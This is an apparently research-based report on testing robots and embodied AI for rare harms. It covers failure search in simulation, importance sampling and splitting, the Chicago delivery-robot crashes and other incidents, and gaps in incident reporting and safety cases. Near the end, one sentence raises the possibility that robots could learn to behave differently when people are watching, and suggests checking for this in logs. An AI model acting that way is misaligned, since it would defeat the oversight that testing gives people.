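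In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked whether failures found by VerifAI also occurred with a real car. They simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. About 2% broke the safety rule, which required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The researchers then staged seven of the versions on a test track with a moving dummy. The car broke the rule in five of eight runs of the two versions that had been unsafe in simulation, hitting the dummy once. It broke the rule in one of 15 runs of the five versions that had been safe.

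Those 23 runs came from only seven versions of one manoeuvre, but the difference is large enough to suggest that simulated failures are a good guide to what to test physically. Such a guide is useful because physical tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to complete about 25 runs.

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of vision-language-action models. A simulated arm had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge. The search began by choosing scenes as different as possible from those it had already run. Once it had recorded both successes and failures, it trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. It then generated random candidate scenes, sorted them by how different they were from earlier ones, ran the first that the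 statistical model predicted would fail, and retrained that model on the result. Another version ran the scene with the best combined score for predicted failure and novelty. Kanwal and colleagues repeated each 200-scene search ten times.

| Policy | Failures in random scenes | Failures in varied scenes | Failures in the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
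| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7B | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing varied scenes made almost no difference, so the gain came from predicting failures. GR00T's success rate "dropped" from 64.4% to 34.7%, as Kanwal and colleagues put it, because the scenes got harder, while the policy stayed the same. The 65.3% failure rate therefore measures how productive the search was, and a better search would produce a higher figure for the same robot. These figures also count failures to pick up an object, not damage.

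Searching for failures with a real robot can break things, so *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) predicts them from edited photographs. Its system, RoboART, takes images from the robot's cameras and uses an image generator to change one thing, such as the lighting or whether a person is standing near the table. It then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of ordinary images. The larger the share of edited images that are unusually far away, the lower the predicted success rate.

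Majumdar and colleagues compared RoboART's predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under 12 changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. For one policy, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, whereas a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would matter more. It can't predict the effect of anything the cameras don't show, such as a heavier pan that looks the same. Predictions that are off by 10 points on average can identify a bad table height, but they are far too imprecise to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

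### Weighting the failures

Importance sampling can turn deliberately difficult tests into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. Suppose a kitchen floor is wet in 1% of real runs, but a tester makes it wet in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. The robot spills coffee in 20 of the wet runs and none of the dry ones. Wet floors are 50 times as common in the tests as in reality, so each spill counts as one-fiftieth of a spill. The 20 spills therefore count as 0.4 spills in 1,000 runs, an estimated rate of one in 2,500.

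The general formula follows from one line of algebra. Let p(x) be the real probability of conditions x, and let h(x) be 1 if the robot does harm in those conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The harm rate is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all conditions. If the tester instead draws conditions with probability q(x), multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

harm rate = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over conditions drawn from q. The tester therefore runs the difficult tests, weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. The method works only if every harmful condition has some chance of being drawn from q.

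Suppose a robot's camera misjudges the sideways position of a glass. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the error to the left exceeds 9 mm, or 4.5 standard deviations, the gripper knocks the glass over. The probability of this is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about once in 294,000 attempts.

In plain simulation, the relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means roughly 30 million runs. With importance sampling, the tester can draw errors from a bell curve of the same width centred on 9 mm, so about half the runs knock over the glass. With x in standard deviations, the weight is

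p(x)/q(x) = e^(10.125 − 4.5x)

A failure at exactly 9 mm has a weight of about 0.00004, and one at 10 mm has a weight of about 0.000004, because larger errors are rarer in reality. About 500 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. At a minute per run, that takes a little over eight hours instead of 57 years.

To centre q on 9 mm, the tester has to know where the failures are, and a search can locate them. But FATE-VLA always runs its top-ranked scene, so it doesn't draw scenes with the known probabilities q(x) needed to calculate the weights. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) combine search and weighted sampling, mainly to collect better training data. They train a model to score each scenario's risk, draw the risky ones more often, and record the probability of each draw so that they can calculate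 the weights.

Some learned policies start each set of movements from random numbers, so they may act differently in two identical scenes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies rare outputs caused by this kind of randomness in generative models that don't control robots. The method slightly changes a model's internal parameters to make a rare output more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce it. The tests covered more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

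### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The estimate of 3.4 in a million depends on the standard deviation being exactly 2 mm. If it is 2.4 mm, which is 20% larger, then 9 mm is only 3.75 standard deviations away, and the robot knocks over a glass once in about 11,300 attempts, 26 times as often. For 100,000 robots that each pick up 20 glasses a day, that is about 177 accidents a day instead of seven.

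If a laboratory measures the camera's error 50 times, its estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 10%, so the true value could well be 20% higher. With 5,000 measurements, it could probably estimate the accident rate to within a factor of about 1.5, provided that the errors follow a bell curve. But if low sun dazzles the camera once in 10,000 attempts, and half of those attempts produce an error above 9 mm, glare alone causes 15 times as many accidents as the simulation predicts. Fifty measurements would almost certainly include no glare.

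Lee and colleagues report how much such assumptions matter in aviation. For the older collision-avoidance system, the probability of a near collision was 0.022% in one large set of simulated encounters and 4.1% in another, nearly 190 times as high. The newer system, ACAS X, reduced that probability by 17 to 54% across all three sets they list, so a simulator may still show which of two robots is safer even when its estimate of each robot's failure rate is wrong.

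*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) describes a way to allow for error in the assumed distribution. The tester counts conditions that come within a chosen distance of causing harm, as well as those that cause it. If the tester treats every error above 8 mm as an accident, the estimated rate for the glass rises from 3.4 to 32 per million. This estimate is more cautious, but it would still be too low if the true standard deviation were 2.4 mm. The tester needs real measurements to decide how wrong the distribution might be.

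Failures may also occur where the tester didn't look. Suppose an error of more than 9 mm to the right also knocks over the glass. The true rate is then 6.8 per million, but 500 runs centred on 9 mm to the left will never include such an error. The tester therefore reports half the true rate, and the estimate looks precise.

He, Tian and colleagues guard against this by mixing in some draws that don't depend on the risk score. If a tenth of the 500 runs use the ordinary bell curve, the average over many repetitions of the whole test is correct. But any single test has only about a one in 6,000 chance of including an error of more than 9 mm to the right. If one occurs, its weight is about 10, and the estimate jumps to 2%, roughly 3,000 times the true rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also warns that estimates become less stable when failures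 occur in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several sampling distributions to deal with this, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in a hundred to one in 100,000.

### Splitting a rare accident into common steps

Splitting methods don't require the tester to choose q. Suppose a pan slips gradually out of a gripper, and the tester marks six stages, ending with the fall. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and a tenth of the runs that reach each stage go on to the next, the pan falls in one run in a million.

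The tester simulates 1,000 runs and saves the exact state of the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. From those states the tester starts 1,000 new runs with fresh random disturbances, and does the same at each later stage. Multiplying the fractions of runs that reach each of the six stages gives the probability of a fall. The procedure takes 6,000 runs and has a relative error of about 23%, if the copied runs are independent. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs to reach the same relative error.

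Splitting works only for accidents that build up through stages a tester can measure, such as a pan sliding. It is poorly suited to a crash into a glass table that the robot's cameras miss, because nothing about the run looks unusual until the crash. Every error in the simulator also carries over into the results.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that importance-sampling results can be biased because the real range of environments is hard to model. Their own method, SureSim, corrects a simulator with paired trials. Testers set up a scene with the real robot, recreate the same scene in simulation, and compare the results. The corrected rate is

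simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

where a result is 1 if the robot does damage and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose bottles topple in 2.4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired trials, the real robot topples 30 bottles and the simulated one topples four. The average difference is 26/200, or 13 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 15.4%.

If the simulator accurately predicts which individual runs will fail, the differences between simulated and real results vary less than the real results do, and testers need fewer real trials for the same precision. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials with this method, but they also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for delicate handling tasks.

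This correction does little for rare harms, because the paired trials will probably include no accidents. If the simulator predicts 3.4 accidents per million trials and neither the real nor the simulated robot has an accident in 200 paired trials, the average difference is zero and the corrected rate is still 3.4 per million. But by the rule of three, 200 real trials without an accident are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, about 4,400 times as high. More simulated runs would not lower that upper limit. The laboratory would need nearly 900,000 real trials without an accident to confirm the simulated rate, and that many trials would make the simulator largely unnecessary.

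Real trials are more informative if testers use them on the dangerous scenes that a search has found, as Fremont and colleagues did on their track. Suppose records from homes show that a lamp cord catches on something breakable once in 10,000 hours, and the robot breaks the object in 30 of 200 staged trials, or 15%. Multiplying the two rates gives about one such breakage in 67,000 hours. A few hundred trials can measure the 15% reasonably well, but the result covers only that scene.

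### Near misses

One option is to count near misses, events that come close to harm without causing any. They are more common than actual harm, so 200 real trials might include dozens. SureSim can also use graded scores, so paired trials could correct a simulator's predictions of, say, how close the robot comes to people.

Testers can estimate how often a robot will cause harm by extrapolating from near misses. Suppose that in 1,000 hours a robot carrying a kettle passes within 30 cm of a person 100 times, within 20 cm ten times and within 10 cm once. Passes become ten times as rare with each 10 cm closer. If the pattern continues, the robot will touch someone once in 10,000 hours. Aviation also relies on near misses. Lee and colleagues describe the probability of a near mid-air collision as the main measure of safety for collision-avoidance systems.

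The track tests by Fremont and colleagues offer a little evidence on whether near misses predict harm. The simulated car had come too close in two versions of the scene, and the only collision on the track happened in one of them, so the simulated near misses helped locate the failure. They were less useful for ranking the other versions. In one of the versions that were safest in simulation, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one run. Two versions with smaller simulated distances had no problems in seven real runs.

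Distance on the track was also an imperfect guide to contact. In the run that ended in a collision, the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the dummy was 2.06 metres. In two runs without a collision, it was smaller, at 1.58 and 1.94 metres. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian near its side can be closer to its centre than one touching its front bumper. Testers would have the same problem if they measured distance from the base of a home robot with a long arm. These tests produced only one collision, which is too few to estimate how many near misses occur for each harm.

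Near misses of one kind may also be a poor guide to the risk of a different kind of harm. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested how simulated robot policies fail as conditions change. On slippery surfaces, the gripper repeatedly lost its hold until time ran out. With more friction, the robot failed less often overall, but the typical failure became a collision with an obstacle. A tester who used slips as a warning sign would have concluded that the robot was less likely to hit obstacles, when the better grip had made collisions more likely.

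Extrapolating from near misses to collisions is least reliable when the two have different causes. A robot that detects a child and passes 15 cm away is steering accurately, but the same robot may hit a glass table because it hasn't detected it. Thousands of close but controlled passes would show how well the robot steers, but almost nothing about how often it fails to detect glass. A near miss with the table would be much more informative, but the robot's log wouldn't record one, because its sensors would have registered the space as empty. Testers would need a separate camera in the room, or a person watching, to record these near misses.

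## What incident records show after deployment

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies drove through the glass of Chicago bus shelters about two days apart. If either robot had only passed close to the glass, its log might have shown nothing unusual. People are likely to notice shattered glass on a sidewalk, so accidents like these reveal some of what testing missed.

### Two broken bus shelters

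A robot operated by Serve Robotics hit a shelter in the West Town neighbourhood on Sunday 22 March. GRASP Lab reports that Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said three sensors had failed simultaneously. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) describes all three sensor systems as failing to detect the shelter's glass, so the sensors may have been working.

Kashani said that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure. But backups help much less if they tend to fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned, and a camera and a laser scanner can both miss clear glass because light passes through it. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor because sound does not pass through glass. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, points out that dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in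 winter, until rain makes it transparent again. A robot that passes a test at a shelter while the glass is dirty could therefore still drive through the same pane after rain.

Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. That should reduce damage there, but if the robots slow down only near known shelters, the change won't help them avoid a new glass door on a shopfront.

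The other robot belonged to Coco Robotics and crashed in Old Town on Tuesday 24 March. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said the sensors had not malfunctioned. He said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post by going through the bus shelter. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through bus shelters. According to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), a person always monitors Coco's robots, while Serve's largely drive themselves. A test of Coco's software alone would have missed the operator's decision. To include it, the laboratory would need to show an operator the same camera images, in the same poor light.

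Accounts differ on when the crashes happened. Popular Science dates the Serve crash to Monday 23 March and puts both crashes within 48 hours. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprint of a Chicago Tribune article, places the Serve crash on Sunday morning. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) puts the Coco crash at about 4 p.m. on Tuesday. GRASP Lab gives an afternoon time for the first crash and 8:30 a.m. for the second, but the two times are probably swapped. If so, the crashes were about 55 hours apart.

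### Injuries, and a train in Miami

| Place and date | Company | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University, September 2023 | Starship | A robot knocked over a university employee | Police report, then a lawsuit |
| West Hollywood, September 2025 | Serve | A robot and a mobility scooter collided | The rider's video |
| Chicago, autumn 2025 | Serve | A man tripped over a robot and needed stitches | News interviews |
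| Miami, January 2026 | Coco | A train destroyed a stalled robot | Video and news interviews |
| Jersey City, reported in May 2026 | Avride | A cyclist broke a shoulder and injured his head | News interviews |

In Arizona, a Starship delivery robot "abruptly" changed direction and ran into a woman, according to a police report described in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*. The robot started to leave, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee asked police for her details so he could offer her the company's insurance information and promo codes. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she was working as a parking attendant in a campus garage and sued Starship almost three years later.

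In Jersey City, a witness saw the robot pull into the street directly in front of the cyclist. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) quotes her as saying it was quick to "try and turn and finish its delivery", until she blocked it with her leg. Avride would not discuss the crash but said it programs its robots to obey traffic laws. In Chicago, Serve's robot backed out of the broken shelter and drove off, dropping glass onto the sidewalk.

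All three robots moved again after the collision, which a laboratory test that ends at first contact would not show. Testers could leave a dummy on the floor after the robot hits it and record for another five minutes to see whether the robot stays still, calls for help, or tries to keep moving over the dummy's legs.

Stopping can also cause an accident. In West Hollywood, the Serve robot repeatedly swerved into the path of a man with cerebral palsy and then braked suddenly, causing a collision with his mobility scooter, according to *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy* (Harter, 2025). A scooter travelling at 2 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in the 0.7 seconds its rider might need to react. A robot that stops closer than that may leave the rider no chance to avoid it, but would still pass a test that checks only whether it stops for people. The rider asked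 Serve to set up an accessibility council, according to *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025).

In Chicago, a man turned a corner, stumbled over a delivery robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The flag was partly a safety measure. Government Technology describes a 33-year-old who needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. The two reports may describe the same man, in which case a count of news reports would include one injury twice. Serve said the person in the second report "simply walked away" without visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

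The robot in Miami was stuck on the railway tracks for about 15 minutes. During that time, a nearby Uber Eats driver told Coco where it was, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. Coco says that people monitor its robots in real time, but monitoring is of little use if nobody can move a disabled robot before a train arrives. The train was carrying passengers, though nobody was hurt. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the federal transport safety board that he could imagine a far more severe collision.

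A rough calculation shows how often an ordinary breakdown could become dangerous. Suppose a robot breaks down once in 10,000 hours and spends 20 seconds of every hour crossing a railway. One breakdown in 180 will happen on the tracks, or one per 1.8 million hours. A fleet of a thousand such robots, each working eight hours a day, would have about 1.6 breakdowns on the tracks a year. Jolts from the rails could make these breakdowns more frequent.

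### Accidents per mile

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents to Chicago in 2025, according to Government Technology, and their robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk. If a handful means five, the rate is about 167 incidents per million miles, with a wide 95% interval of 54 to 389 because there were so few incidents. Some of the incidents were probably not the robots' fault. City records list a robot recovered from a canal and three that were "flipped".

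By 8 December 2025, more than 350 residents had filed reports through the website of a petition to pause the trial, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). That is about 70 times the companies' total, but people who dislike the robots have more reason to visit the website, and the two counts measure different things. The residents' most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crossing, CBS News found. Some residents reported collisions, including with pets and cyclists, according to petition organiser Josh Robertson in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*.

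Chicago could estimate how many collisions both sides miss. It receives monthly reports from the companies, and since December 2025 it has had a category for delivery robots on its 311 complaints line. Wildlife biologists use a formula for estimating animal populations that also works for two overlapping lists:

total ≈ (collisions on list A × collisions on list B) ÷ collisions on both lists

Suppose the companies report 20 collisions, residents report 30, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30/6 = 100. Together the lists contain 44 different collisions, so about 56 are on neither list. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a collision more likely to appear on the other. A collision that leaves somebody bleeding will probably be on both, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

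Starship Technologies reports worldwide totals of 23 million kilometres and more than 10 million deliveries by 2026. The accidents in Arizona and Tallinn, the two with injuries described so far, work out at roughly one per 7 million miles. Chicago's figure of 167 incidents per million miles is more than a thousand times as high, but it covers all the safety incidents that companies had to disclose, whereas the Starship figure covers only accidents with injuries that reached the press. The gap therefore doesn't show that Starship's robots are a thousand times safer.

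Miles may also be the wrong measure of exposure for accidents at road crossings, like the one in Tallinn. A robot that stays on a campus with few roads could travel as far as one that often crosses streets, with much less risk of such an accident. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 46 million a year. If one crossing in 10 million led to an accident, the fleet would have four or five a year.

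Coco's claim of one shelter crash in more than a million miles has a similar weakness, because it combines cities with different streets. A robot has more chances to hit a glass shelter on a street lined with them than on one lined with hedges. Dividing Chicago's crashes by the miles driven there would give a fairer measure for Chicago, but it would tend to overestimate the long-run rate if the city was singled out because two robots crashed there.

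### Who must report a delivery accident

The City of Chicago (2022) said its trial would help determine how the robots could fit into sidewalk traffic. The permits require Coco and Serve to report injuries to the city. WBEZ Chicago reports that two city departments review the companies' monthly reports and that petitioners want the city to release its safety and accessibility data. Without that data, outsiders can't check what the companies counted as an incident.

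Other cities may hold no such reports. In 2023, the journalist Jason Koebler asked four public bodies in San Francisco, including the mayor's office and the sheriff's department, for incident reports about Serve's delivery robots. *Serve delivery robot reports* shows that all four said they had no responsive documents. There may still have been accidents that were reported to another department or not reported at all.

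Federal crash reporting appears to leave out sidewalk robots. An order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires the motor vehicle makers and operators it names to report crashes of automated vehicles on publicly accessible roads. US law defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways. A robot made for sidewalks doesn't fit that definition well, even while it is crossing a street. The accident that hurt the cyclist in Jersey City may therefore not have been reportable to NHTSA, even though he was riding on a public road.

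Before the order, NHTSA had few timely sources of crash reports, and these were inconsistent across manufacturers. The same now seems true of sidewalk robots.

### Driverless vans, taxis and pets

A driverless delivery van is a motor vehicle, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order can apply to its maker. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, transport to hospital and the release of an air bag among the conditions that make a crash reportable.

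A mandatory crash report from Miami Beach in July 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, covers the vehicles' movements, the injury and whether the automated system was driving. A driverless Waymo taxi had stopped for another car, which then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, sending the bicycle into the front of the taxi. The taxi had not caused the crash, but Waymo had to report it because an ambulance took the cyclist to hospital. Less detail is public about the accident in Jersey City, for which there is a witness's account and a short statement from Avride.

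Researchers can calculate crash rates when they have both crash reports and mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars can identify even very minor contact, whereas drivers often leave minor collisions unreported (Waymo, 2023), so a comparison that included every scrape would make the driverless cars look worse than they are. IIHS still thinks federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement.

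These reports are a poor source on accidents involving animals. The main conditions for reporting include hospital treatment and air bag deployment, but an injured pet goes to a vet, and hitting one is unlikely to set off an air bag. A company might still have to report such an accident on other grounds. In October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a local shop, and another Waymo taxi hit a dog the following month. A delivery van that pulls away from the kerb many times a day would pose the same risk to a cat underneath it.

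### Warehouses

In July 2021, a fire broke out in a London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado after three robots collided, according to the company. The robots run on a grid above stacks of groceries, away from people, so a test with dummies and force gauges would not have revealed the hazard. Ocado had already lost its Andover warehouse in 2019 to a fire that started with a robot's battery-charging equipment.

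Suppose 3,000 warehouse robots run 20 hours a day and each collides with something once in 100,000 operating hours. The warehouse will have a collision about every 40 hours. If one in a thousand collisions starts a fire, there will be a fire roughly every four and a half years. A site that recorded only injuries could have hundreds of collisions before its records showed any danger. The operator could learn more by crashing a few old robots with charged batteries in a fireproof room.

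Warehouses have better injury records than sidewalks because workers' injuries are reportable. US employers must report a death to OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. Large warehouses also submit annual totals of injuries and hours worked. These figures give an injury rate per worker-hour but not per robot-hour, and they leave out damaged stock.

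Studies comparing Amazon's warehouses with and without robots conflict. In 2020, the investigative newsroom Reveal reported that serious injuries were more than 50% more common in warehouses with robots. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran later found about 40% fewer severe injuries in robotic warehouses, but 77% more non-severe ones. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, because an injury that moves someone to lighter duties without time off can count as serious in one study and non-severe in another.

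Most of these injuries probably did not involve a robot hitting anyone. When robots bring shelves to a worker, the worker walks less but may have to lift and reach more often, so a strained shoulder can be a foreseeable result of using the robots. Higher injury rates could also have other causes, such as larger or busier sites. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow the same warehouses before and after the robots arrived and compare them with similar warehouses that did not add robots.

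### Homes

In 2015, a woman in South Korea was napping on her floor when a robot vacuum sucked in her hair, and emergency workers had to free her. The vacuum was cleaning as usual in a home where people sleep on the floor.

About 34 million consumer robots were sold in 2025 alone, so there are many opportunities for accidents in homes. Companies can count the runs of internet-connected robots, but they can count a scratched table leg only if the robot detects it or the owner complains.

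US companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. In the EU, manufacturers must notify authorities of accidents in which a product caused death or serious harm to someone's health. Minor property damage, such as a broken vase, would not normally be recorded under either rule. A recall means that a company found a fault worth correcting, but it doesn't measure how often the fault hurt people.

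Hospital records can miss rare injuries to people as well. The American injury database used to build Google's ASIMOV tests covers about 100 of the roughly 5,000 hospitals with emergency departments, so each recorded injury represents about 50 nationwide. If home robots sent 50 people to emergency departments in a year, the sample would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A clerk may also write "tripped over vacuum cleaner" without noting that it was a robot.

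Insurance claims are a better source on property damage, but only for losses above the policy's deductible. An owner with a $500 deductible has no reason to claim for a $300 rug. Claims will therefore show floods and fires more reliably than scratches, and an insurer may not record whether the robot or the owner left the tap running.

Humanoid robots have been in homes too briefly for their accident records to show much, and their best-known accidents happened elsewhere. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* describes one that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and another that fell over on a stage in Shenzhen. These accidents may be a poor guide to the risks in homes, because a robot performing for a crowd may move faster than one folding towels, and a spectator behaves differently from a toddler who follows the robot from room to room.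 The companies running trials in homes have the most relevant evidence, including how long their robots worked and how often a remote operator had to step in.

### What the records distort

A harm enters a public record only if someone notices it, connects it with the robot and reports it. Suppose home robots scratch 1,000 pieces of furniture. If owners notice half the scratches, blame the robot for half of those and complain about a tenth of the ones they blame on it, the manufacturer will receive 25 complaints. If the same robots also scald one person badly enough to need hospital treatment, that case will probably be reported, and the records will then show 25 scratches for one scald instead of 1,000.

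Video distorts the record further. People share clips of robots smashing through glass, but a robot that bruises an ankle on an empty street may leave no trace online. Disability Scoop mentions that one comment on the West Hollywood video had more than 4,400 likes. That much attention can push a company to respond, but it doesn't show how often robots block scooters. Reported accidents may also rise because more people have started filming robots.

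The databases that collect these reports can take months to add an incident. The AI Incident Database created its entry for the Miami collision, *Incident 1440* (2026), 79 days after the event, and its entries for the two Chicago crashes more than 100 days after they happened. A count of the entries in June 2026 would have missed both of the shelters broken in Chicago.

Incident databases can also be wrong. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, an AI-generated entry, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms caused by Serve's and Coco's expansion in that city. This looks like the Jersey City accident, which involved an Avride robot. According to the same entry, the source article is about humanoids and describes no actual harm. A researcher who trusted the entry could assign the injury to the wrong city and companies, and count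 it twice. The OECD's entry on the Miami collision, *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami*, is consistent with other accounts, so the database is still useful for finding accidents if someone checks the original reports.

Companies can correct some of these distortions because they have the mileage, camera recordings and repair bills. They also have reasons not to publish these records. A company that reported every minor injury would look worse than a competitor that kept its records private. Serve Robotics tells investors that defects in its robots could lead to injury, property damage, recalls and liability claims.

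### Comparing test results with later harm

To find out whether a test predicts harm, researchers need test scores and accident rates for the same robots. The public records of the accidents in Chicago, Miami, Arizona and Jersey City don't include the robots' earlier test results, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Serve's robot had passed, failed or never taken a test with clean glass.

The closest results for robots compare one kind of test with another. Fremont and colleagues showed that a self-driving car was more likely to break a safety rule on a test track in scenes where it had broken the rule in simulation. Memmesheimer and colleagues found that a robot that cleaned up coffee in a controlled trial spread it around in a public trial. Neither study counted injuries or damage in ordinary use.

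Car safety researchers have made the full comparison between test results and real accidents. In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall checked the crash-test star ratings from the European programme Euro NCAP against real collisions between two cars, comparing the injuries in each car. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Because both cars were in the same collision, the researchers did not need to know how far either had driven. The study measured how well cars protect people in a crash but not how often they crash, and the frequency of accidents matters just as much for a household robot.

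Once robots are on sale, they quickly accumulate enough operating hours for researchers to compare models. Suppose one model breaks something valuable ten times per million hours and another, which scored better in the laboratory, five times. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4.7 million hours for each model, or around 70 breakages in total. With 100,000 robots of each model running two hours a day, this would take 24 days, or about eight months if owners reported only one breakage in ten.

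Unequal reporting is harder to correct. If the safer model has a "report damage" button in its app and the other has only a telephone line that often goes unanswered, the safer model may collect more complaints. Researchers could reduce this bias by inspecting a random sample of homes with each model in the same way.

The robots on sale are also a selected group, because a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in testing will usually fix it or cancel the product. Researchers can therefore rarely observe how much harm a robot that failed testing would have done. If every model on the market has passed the same test, researchers can't tell from a pass which models are safer, even if the test kept some very dangerous robots out of homes. Graded scores, such as how close each robot came to a glass panel in 100 trials, would be more useful.

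Frequent software updates also make incident records harder to interpret, because an accident with one version is weak evidence of whether a test of an earlier version was accurate. An accident report would need to give the software version and whether a remote operator was in control, as well as the time, the place and the damage.

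## Whether passing the tests shows that a robot is safe enough

A company about to launch a robot has no accident reports of its own, so it has to argue from tests. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, support the smallest ones with evidence and record what could undermine each claim.

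*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example for a coding agent rather than a robot. The main claim in the example is that the agent, including any updates it receives, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. A robot maker that copied this claim would have to say whether it covers each robot separately or the whole fleet. If it covers each robot separately, a fleet of 100,000 could cause about ten unacceptable harms every three months within the limit. If it covers the whole fleet and each robot runs two hours a day, the limit is less than one such harm in 180 billion hours of operation, which no test could show.

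For a home robot that has passed its tests, the argument usually has five premises:

1. The manufacturer listed the important hazards.
2. Testers examined each hazard under conditions like those of use.
3. A robot that passes the tests will behave safely in use.
4. There were enough tests to support the claimed rate of harm.
5. The robot in use is the robot that the testers examined.

### From the list of hazards to the claimed rate

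Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a home, but a manufacturer can partly solve this problem by listing outcomes instead of causes. For example, "hot liquid touches a person" covers a cracked mug, a jogged arm and causes nobody thought of. Tsai and colleagues similarly want a safety claim to name the outcome it protects, the supporting evidence, the people who may change or bypass the protection, and the ways the robot can still recover. Listing outcomes helps less when the robot can't detect the danger. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot with no sense of smell that could serve spoiled milk.

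Test homes also differ from buyers' homes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that developers record which robot bodies, sensors, tasks, hazards and failures their training and testing covered. A buyer with a glass staircase could then see that no test included one. The record discourages the company from claiming more than its tests support, but it doesn't make the tests more representative.

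Even a well-chosen test may be a poor guide to later behaviour. Tsai and colleagues write that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the danger, based on particular evidence at a particular time. If someone moves the pitcher after the robot has checked that it can safely lift the lamp, the check is out of date. Sinha and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that robots could learn to behave differently when people are watching. A company could look for this by comparing logs from supervised and unsupervised hours.

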